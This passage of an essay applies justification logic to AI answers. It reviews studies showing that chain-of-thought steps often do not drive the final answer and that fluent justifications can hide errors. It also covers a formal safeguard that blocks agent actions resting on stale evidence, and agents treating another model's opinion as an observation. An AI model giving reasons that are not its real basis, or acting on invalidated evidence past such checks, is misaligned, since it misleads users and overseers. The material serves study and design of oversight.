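
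Even when the reasoning matters, a reader can't easily tell which part did. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured a step's importance by stopping the model before and after it and sampling 50 continuations each time:

importance = P(same final answer | text including the step) − P(same final answer | text before the step).

In one geometry problem, a step that began "Alternatively, maybe I made an error" changed nothing. A later, similar-sounding step uncovered a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%. In the most closely studied model, fewer than 3% of steps changed the probability by a clear margin. The best of four AI judges identified these steps far less accurately than measurement noise would allow. Training a judge for the task helped a good deal with wrong answers but little with right ones.

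Du and colleagues also combined this measure with a planted hint. Without the hint, 58% of the answers from Qwen3-1.7B contained at least one step that mattered, compared with 15% with the hint. The measure counts a step as unimportant even if it mentions the hint. A model can therefore accurately acknowledge a hint while the rest of its reasoning plays no part in its answer. The models tested had at most 8 billion weights, and the strongest systems of December 2026 may behave differently.

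### Whether written reasons help a reader catch errors

None of these tests shows whether the stated reasons are good ones. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, ask whether a justification helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. A rater first judges an answer without the justification, and then a rater judges it with the justification. The answers fall into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether the first verdict was correct. The score is the average accuracy of the second verdict over the groups, each with equal weight:

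v = ¼ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄).

The weighting stops a rater who accepts every answer from scoring well. If a model is right 90% of the time, that rater is also right 90% of the time. On this measure, they get 1 in the two groups of right answers and 0 in the two groups of wrong ones, which averages to 0.5.

In the human study, 19 students each judged eight answers to competition mathematics problems without a justification and eight with one. They were right 83.6% of the time without a justification and 80.9% with one. This difference of four verdicts out of 152 is too small to show that justifications do harm, but it gives no sign that they help. Three AI raters that had to answer immediately improved from 55.0% to 84.8% when they saw the justification. They did equally well without it, at 85.0%, when they could reason before answering.

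Across seven models, the most accurate tended to get the lowest scores for the usefulness of their justifications, mainly because raters missed more of their errors. This may be partly a selection effect, since the errors a strong model still makes are likely to be subtle. But Zhu and colleagues found a similar change within one model, Tulu 3.1 8B, on school mathematics. On wrong answers that had fooled the rater when shown without a justification, the rater's accuracy with a justification fell from 0.717 to 0.602 after the model was trained on human preferences between answers. They suspect that such training makes all answers more fluent and so removes the signs of a mistake.

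They then rewrote the justifications of three small models while keeping the answers fixed. The original scores were between 0.63 and 0.78.

| What the rewriting added | Change on mathematics | Change on factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| A clearer, simpler or more formal style | −0.080 to +0.030 | −0.014 to +0.043 |
| A comparison with other answers to the same question | +0.024 to +0.083 | −0.069 to +0.036 |
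| A fact check by a stronger model | Not tested | +0.026 to +0.086 |

Making the least confident answers sound uncertain hardly helped, because the models' confidence often did not indicate which answers were wrong. Only new information raised the score consistently. In the last row, though, the rewritten text marks individual claims as incorrect, so the reader is relying on the fact checker. The measure also differs from t:F in how it treats wrong answers. A wrong answer has no conclusive justification, but a text that gives one can score well if it lets the reader see that.

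Readers tend to trust an answer more just because it comes with reasons. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or when the system provided sources. A reader can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject, so it is one of the few warnings available to someone who can't check the facts.

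A more orderly format might make a model's stated reasons easier to check. In *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) borrow a format from legal and military writing that puts the conclusion first and the evidence after it. Legal theorists separate how a judge arrives at a decision from how the judge defends it, and the format concerns only the defence. If a model writes its answer before any reasoning, the reasons it writes afterwards cannot have produced that answer.

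On yes-or-no questions in law, medicine and finance, four models with 12 to 14 billion parameters averaged 83.9% accuracy with this format, compared with 78.6% when they reasoned step by step and 80.9% when they gave only the answer. Removing the instructions to state the conclusion clearly lowered accuracy to 51.0% overall and to 35.1% on the financial questions. Losing a helpful format is unlikely to lower accuracy that much on yes-or-no questions, so the scoring program probably failed to find many of the models' answers.

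Qian and colleagues assess a justification with six measures of its form, such as its use of headings, technical terms and phrases like "based on". A text can satisfy all six and still contain false statements. Qian and colleagues warn that structured justifications may make wrong answers more convincing, which is consistent with what Zhu and colleagues found about fluency.

### When the real basis matters

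Some researchers hold that a good argument is enough to justify an answer, however the model produced it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by matching similar cases from its training and then explains it with textbook medicine. A doctor can check the explanation against the textbook and the patient. If it holds up, the doctor has a justification for the diagnosis, and the way the model reached the diagnosis does not weaken that justification.

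This argument is right about any claim whose support the reader has checked in full. But further evidence can defeat even good reasons. Suppose the assistant settles on "free" because of the sister's remark and then looks for reasons. It may cite the rule and the record but leave out a newer page that suspends free shipping for a week. Both documents are genuine, so a customer who checks them will find nothing wrong. An assistant that had weighed all the documents before answering would be more likely to mention the page. So how a model reached its answer is evidence about what its argument omits.

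The basis for a diagnosis also matters for later patients. If the model reached its diagnosis by matching the patient to old cases, it may misdiagnose a later patient who resembles the wrong cases, even if its textbook explanations have been good so far. Barez and colleagues make this point about systematic errors. Anyone who uses many of a model's answers but checks only a few is relying on the process that produces the answers.

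On the simplest account of belief, the assistant believes that the order ships free if it would say so when asked, whatever its reasons. People hold many beliefs whose origins they have forgotten or misreport. The opposing view, that we cannot say what a model believes without knowing the real basis for its answer, is therefore too strong as it stands. We do need the real basis to make the stronger claim that the assistant believes the order ships free *because of* the rule and the record. Barez and colleagues think it fair to expect more of models than of people here, partly because researchers may inspect a model's activations, which they cannot freely do with a person's thoughts.

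The shop can test this stronger claim by changing one thing at a time. If the claim is true, the assistant should quote a charge when the record is changed to show 40 euros, and it should still answer "free" for the order of 62 euros when the sister's remark is removed. The claim does not require a complete account of the computation.

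## Checking evidence in a deployed system

Suppose the shop's assistant passes this test and answers "free" because of the rule and the record. Its answer is still only as reliable as those two documents. Unlike a proof, they can go out of date, because a shop can change its rules and a customer can change an order. When F is a claim about the world, the t in t:F is usually one of four things.

| Evidence | What it shows directly | What else must be true |
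|---|---|---|
| A document | The page contains a certain rule | The page is current and covers this order |
| A database record | Someone stored a certain value | The value was right and nothing has changed since |
| A tool result | The tool returned this output for these inputs | The inputs were right, the tool works and the result is recent |
| Another model's opinion | The model produced these words | The model is reliable on questions like this one |

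A system's logs can usually settle the middle column. Most of the risk is in the last one, and justification logic can keep the two apart. Let k be the log entry that shows that a page contains the shop's rule p→q, and let b be the reason for trusting the page:

k:(the page contains p→q)

b:(if the page contains p→q, then p→q).

The application axiom gives [b·k]:(p→q). The r that stood for the rule in the parcel example was short for b·k. If the page turns out to be five years old, b fails, but k still justifies the claim about what the page contains.

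The axioms cannot express this failure because, under the sum axioms, new evidence never removes an old justification. *A logic of defeasible argumentation* (Pandžić 2022) traces the problem to justification logic's origins in mathematics, where results accumulate and nobody has to weigh conflicting reasons.

Dating claims solves some of these problems. If the shop drops its free-shipping rule in June, a page from March still justifies the claim that orders above 50 euros shipped free in March, but it shouldn't be used for an order in December. Dates don't help when two pages contradict each other about the same day, or when someone discovers that a page was wrong all along.

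### Reasons that other reasons can defeat

Default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, lets an agent draw a conclusion provisionally if it is consistent with what the agent already accepts. Pandžić rebuilt it with justification terms. In a chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Castagna, Mosca and colleagues, 2021), Pandžić gives default rules this form:

if t:F, and (u·t):G is consistent with what the agent has accepted, then (u·t):G.

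The chapter's example extends one from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Let e be the evidence that Petersen is Swedish, and let g be a generalisation about Swedes that justifies "if Petersen is Swedish, he is not a Roman Catholic". By default, g·e is a reason to believe that Petersen is not a Roman Catholic. The agent may then learn two more things:

- Petersen's parents emigrated from Austria. This is a reason not to apply g to Petersen, but it does not show that he is a Catholic. Logicians call such a reason an undercutter.
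- Petersen went to Saint Eric's, the Roman Catholic cathedral in Stockholm, at Christmas. This is a separate reason to believe that he is a Catholic, and it rebuts g·e.

If the agent learns only about the cathedral, the default rules support two incompatible positions, one for each conclusion. If it also learns about the parents, the undercutter eliminates g·e, and the agent concludes that Petersen is a Catholic. In general, an agent can keep a reason if the reasons it accepts undercut everything that undercuts that reason.

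In the shop example, a note that the help page belongs to the French branch would undercut r, but it would not show that the customer has to pay. The old page's claim that no order ships free rebuts r·d, so the logic again leaves two positions. This describes the evidence accurately, but the customer needs one answer. The shop can provide one by adding another default, that a page with a newer version does not justify claims about current orders. This default undercuts the old page.

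Pandžić's agents start from facts that nothing can defeat. A shop has few such facts, since even the 62 euros can change if the customer removes an item. Pandžić has also developed a version in which new information can attack the starting facts. In every version, somebody still has to notice that the note about the French branch concerns this rule and record it as an undercutter.

### Evidence with a probability

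Other logicians attach numbers to evidence. Kokkinis (2015), in *The Complexity of Non-Iterated Probabilistic Justification Logic*, studies a logic that can express "t justifies F with probability at least 30%", and gives the comparison of different sources of information as its main use. Write P≥0.9 for "with probability at least 0.9", and suppose that the shop accepts

P≥0.9 (r:(p→q)) and P≥0.95 (d:p).

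The probability that at least one of these justifications fails is at most 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. Whenever both hold, the application axiom gives [r·d]:q. So P≥0.85 ([r·d]:q), whether or not the two failures are independent.

This measures the doubt about r and d but does not remove the problem with sums. If the logic keeps the sum axioms, r·d together with the old page justifies q whenever r·d does, so the combined evidence also justifies q with probability at least 0.85. To take the old page into account, the shop itself would have to lower the figures of 0.9 and 0.95.

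There are several variants. *Justification Logics in a Fuzzy Setting* (2014) describes an earlier system by Robert Milnikel, in which the number measures confidence in t as evidence for F. The paper proposes basing such systems on fuzzy logic, where truth has degrees. *Subset models for justification logic* (2019) adds probabilities to models that interpret terms as sets of situations, and shows that these models cover a method by Artemov for combining probabilistic evidence.

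*The Complexity of Probabilistic Justification Logic* (2017) presents the most useful variant for deployed systems, in which the justified claim can also contain a probability. The formula P≥0.9 (t:F) means that it is at least 90% likely that t justifies F, while t:(P≥0.9 F) means that t justifies the claim that F is at least 90% likely. A good weather forecast is evidence of the second kind, as is the output of any instrument with a known error rate.

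### A readiness check and a later edit

Defaults and probabilities describe the evidence for a claim. A system that acts must also decide whether it may use that evidence for a particular action at that moment. Alglave and Cousot (2026) propose a formal account of this decision in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*. In their example, an AI agent helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The successful check is still in the agent's context, but it concerns the earlier draft.

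Alglave and Cousot distinguish three knowledge bases, each of which consists of facts and rules for deriving further claims.

| Knowledge base | Contents | In the passport example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted domain knowledge | The facts and rules that define when reliance is correct | A draft is ready if its picture is acceptable, its form is complete and Oma has confirmed it |
| Sources | Claims extracted from pages, files and tool results | The picture, form and confirmation records |
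| Context | The messages selected for one call to a component | "The form check passed" |

The domain knowledge is the standard for judging the running system, which need not have that knowledge itself. In each knowledge base, a claim has one of four statuses: justified (the rules derive the claim but not its negation), refuted (they derive only the negation), both (they derive the claim and its negation) or neither (they derive neither one).

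With these statuses, new evidence can count against old evidence. Adding a fact never removes a derivation, but it can make a claim's negation derivable too, which changes the claim's status from "justified" to "both". If the shop's sources include the rule, the record and the old page, "this order ships free" has the status "both", and the assistant is not allowed to rely on it. The sources are not ranked, so the claim stays blocked until someone removes the old page. This is more cautious than default logic, in which a newer page can override an older one.

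A claim in a message is reliable if it meets five conditions:

- The message actually asserts the claim.
- The message has the status "justified" in the context.
- The source item that the message refers to has the status "justified" in the sources.
- The claim has the status "justified" in the domain knowledge.
- The source item supports this particular claim.

The last condition is necessary because a system may store different things in the same form. Suppose the passport app produces the same thumbnail from a scan with readable digits and a scan whose digits are too blurred to read. The thumbnail shows that an image arrived, but it doesn't by itself support the claim that the digits are readable. The condition on domain knowledge is the most demanding. It works much like factivity, since a reliable claim is correct by the application's own standard.

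Before the system acts, a program called a safeguard checks three more things. Every piece of evidence that the action cites must appear in the log, with no later event that invalidates it. The log must contain any permission the action requires. The action must also have the effect that the record describes, and the application must allow that effect. The passport example then runs as follows:

1. The picture and form checks pass, and Oma confirms the first draft. The agent asks to mark this draft as ready, and the safeguard accepts.
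2. Oma edits the form, which creates a second draft. A monitoring service records the edit.
3. The agent asks to mark the second draft as ready. Its context contains a message that this draft is ready, and it cites the checks of the first one.
4. The safeguard rejects the request because the edit has invalidated the form check as evidence.

The request also fails because neither the sources nor the domain knowledge justifies the claim that the second draft is ready, and Oma has not confirmed this draft. Nothing has defeated the old check, which still justifies the claim that the first draft's form was complete, but it isn't evidence about the second draft.

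A language model can make the same mistake without any edit. In another part of the example, a neural network receives the context containing the first draft's checks and can return either "the first draft is ready" or "the second draft is ready". The safeguard accepts the first message and rejects the second. It applies the same conditions to every message, whether a neural network or an ordinary program produced it.

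### What the safeguard has to observe

Suppose Oma edits the form just before the agent marks the first draft as ready, and no service records the edit. The log is the same as it would be if she had done nothing. If the safeguard can use only the readiness service, which detects nothing in either case, it must accept both requests or reject both.

Alglave and Cousot prove that a safeguard can accept exactly the acceptable actions if and only if any two possible situations it cannot distinguish require the same decision. They also prove what happens when two such situations require different decisions. The best sound safeguard, meaning one that never accepts an action that fails the checks, then accepts an action only when it passes in every situation that fits the observations, so it must reject some acceptable actions.

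This rule has the same form as Hintikka's definition of belief, where the remaining worlds are the situations that fit the observations. The possible-worlds model is appropriate here because the safeguard lacks information. Unlike the contestant with 8051, who needed more time, the safeguard could not detect Oma's edit by reasoning further about the log.

Adding the service that monitors edits solves the problem, because it returns different observations in the two situations. Choosing what to observe can be hard when there are many services and situations, because the chosen services must together distinguish every acceptable situation from every unacceptable one. A given selection is quick to check, but deciding whether some selection of at most k services is enough is NP-complete, even if each service returns only yes or no and only one situation is unacceptable. This may not matter much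 in practice, since ten services have only 1,024 possible selections.

The safeguard needs more information to explain a rejection than to make one. It may give a reason only if that reason is true in every situation that fits the observations. If it rejects because Oma might have edited the form, it can't report that she edited it.

Another theorem extends these checks from single actions to everything the system does. The system never takes a forbidden action if every accepted action passes the checks, the application's policy permits every action that passes them, and the log correctly records what each component did. The theorem does not cover what users and the outside world do.

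Storing less information can also create false conclusions. Suppose an app has one rule that every picture it has observed is a candidate, and another that every picture that has passed a check is usable. If the app stores both "candidate" and "checked" as "picture present", the second rule applies to every candidate, and an unchecked picture counts as usable. Alglave and Cousot prove that, among the simplifications an application permits, there is always a coarsest one that preserves the exact status of every claim the application designates. An algorithm can find it in polynomial time if each rule has at most one premise. With even two premises per rule, deciding whether a single merger is safe can be as hard as recognising tautologies.

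### Closure under the application's rules

All three knowledge bases are closed under their rules, so a claim counts as derivable however many steps its derivation takes. Logical omniscience therefore returns, but only for the rules that the application supplies, which need not include the laws of logic. The passport example has one domain rule for each draft, which derives readiness from the picture, the form and the confirmation, so a contradiction does not make every claim derivable.

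Closure also does less harm here because the knowledge bases describe what follows from the facts and rules, as implicit belief does, rather than what a language model has worked out. That is the right standard for judging an answer. The shop assistant that quotes 4.90 euros fails by this standard even if it never combined the rule and the record.

The safeguard, however, has to compute the closure, because a claim counts as "justified" only if the rules do not derive its negation. A derivation can show that a claim follows, but with infinitely many rules and facts, no program can always establish that the negation does not follow, so a safeguard would need something close to real omniscience. Finite knowledge bases avoid this problem. In one test, the median check time rose from 4 to 93 microseconds as the number of events rose from 8 to 304, although preparing the data for the largest case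 took about an eighth of a second.

If the domain knowledge is not fully known, the application can supply a lower and an upper bound on it. Any claim that follows from the lower bound also follows from the real domain knowledge, and any claim that follows from the real domain knowledge also follows from the upper bound. A claim that follows from the upper bound but not the lower remains unsettled, so the safeguard has no grounds to accept an action that depends on it.

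Much of the work falls to whoever builds the application. They have to supply:

- the domain facts and rules, or bounds on them;
- which claims each message expresses and asserts;
- which sources support which claims;
- which later events invalidate which evidence;
- whose permission each action needs, and which effects are allowed;
- what can change in the world without the system's involvement.

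Alglave and Cousot do not construct or verify any of this. For the shop, the first item includes the fact that this order is above 50 euros, and the fourth includes the rule that a change to an order invalidates earlier records of its value. The second item may be the hardest, because an assistant writes free text. If a language model translates that text into claims, any errors it makes come before the checks begin.

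Their tests are small and use invented cases. Two of the cases involved exporting a passport form as a PDF. Both exports had permission, but Oma had edited one draft after confirming it, and the full check blocked only that export. In another test, the full check allowed all three valid actions and blocked all five invalid ones. Checking only permissions and records blocked one of the five. Removing a separate check on the pattern of logged events let one invalid action through. Removing any one of the five main acceptance checks changed nothing because the remaining checks still blocked every invalid action, so the test can't show which of those five are necessary. The tests didn't use a live language model, so their results can't be used to estimate error rates in deployment.

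### Opinions that arrive through a tool

The fourth kind of evidence, another model's opinion, is the most disputed. In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that common agent software treats such opinions as facts. In their example, an agent calls a tool named "risk expert", which passes the question to a second language model. The second model outputs a guess that the risk is high, and the software adds this guess to the agent's context as a tool result, just as it would add the output of a database query. They call this semantic laundering because a weakly supported claim gains a higher status just by passing through a trusted interface.

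They divide tools into three classes:

- An observer reports the state of the world, as a sensor or a database query does. Its results can count as observations.
- A computation transforms existing observations in a fixed way, for instance by sorting or filtering them. Its results can count as observations too.
- A generator produces new claims, as a language model does. Its results can't count as observations.

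Their main theorem says that circular justification is inevitable under three assumptions, which they think hold for most agent software today:

1. The system treats the agent's claims and tool results as the same kind of claim.
2. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever the class of the tool.
3. It gives each claim a status, such as permission to assert it outright, and claims from a language model can affect this status.

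The agent makes a claim and sends it to the "expert" tool, whose model returns an opinion. Under the second assumption, this opinion counts as an observation, and under the third, it can raise the status of the agent's claim. Romanchuk and Bondar call this self-licensing, because one generated claim has certified another. They conclude that better models, better calibration and using one model to judge another cannot solve the problem. They propose labeling every tool with its class and not counting the output of generators as observations.

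The theorem proves less than its name suggests. As Romanchuk and Bondar accept, the second assumption causes trouble only if generators are among the tools. If they are, assuming it already means assuming that the system treats opinions as observations, so little remains to prove. The result is also circular only if the two models count as a single source, but two sources of the same kind can support each other, as two human witnesses can.

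### A second model with a known error rate

A more serious objection is that an opinion from a model with a known error rate is evidence. Suppose the shop has compared a second model's answers with thousands of real invoices. The model answers "free" for 95% of the orders that ship free and for 5% of those that do not. If 70% of orders ship free, the odds of free shipping are 7 to 3 before the model answers. An answer of "free" multiplies those odds by 19 (0.95/0.05), raising them to 133 to 3, a probability of about 98%. Medical tests are useful for the same reason, even though a positive result is only evidence of the disease.

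This objection succeeds even by Romanchuk and Bondar's own definitions. They hold that a step strengthens a claim only if it adds an observation or a rule of inference whose correctness someone has established independently. The second model's answer is in the log, so it is an observation that the model gave this answer. The comparison with invoices supplies the rule. Let k now be the log entry and b the comparison:

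k:(the second model answered "free")

b:(if it answered "free", then P≥0.97 q).

Then [b·k]:(P≥0.97 q) holds, so b·k justifies the claim that free shipping is very likely. Romanchuk and Bondar exclude rules that a model has generated, but this rule is about the model's output and comes from the invoices. They are therefore wrong that a generator's output always provides weak support, though they are right that passing it through a tool adds no support. Without the comparison there is no b, and the answer justifies only the claim that the model gave that answer.

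When one model checks another, the two may make the same mistakes, which would make a confirmation weaker evidence. Suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time and the second model confirms 95% of its correct answers. If the second model confirms only 5% of the wrong answers, a confirmation raises the probability that the assistant is right to 99%. If it shares many of the assistant's errors and confirms 60% of the wrong answers, the probability rises only to 93%. The shop therefore has to measure how often the second model catches the assistant's own mistakes, using the kind of orders the assistant sends for checking. If the assistant sends only unusual orders, a rate measured on ordinary ones may be far too high.

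The three tool classes are also too coarse. A database query counts as an observer, but a language model may have written the entry it returns. Suppose the shop's assistant guesses that a customer qualifies for free shipping and saves this in the customer's notes. A month later, another session retrieves the note as a record. Labelling the tool doesn't prevent this, so each entry has to keep a label showing what produced it. Conversely, a generator's output can be as certain as any other evidence if a program can check it, as with a formal proof.

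Alglave and Cousot's conditions handle both cases better, because they apply to the claim and its sources instead of the tool. The saved guess fails unless the sources and the domain knowledge support it, and a generated message passes if they support it. But their statuses don't come in degrees, so an opinion that is 98% likely to be right must either count as support or not. The application has to set the threshold, which should depend on how serious a mistake would be. Wrongly promising free shipping costs the shop 4.90 euros, so 98% is probably enough there, but it would be too low for a decision to issue a passport.
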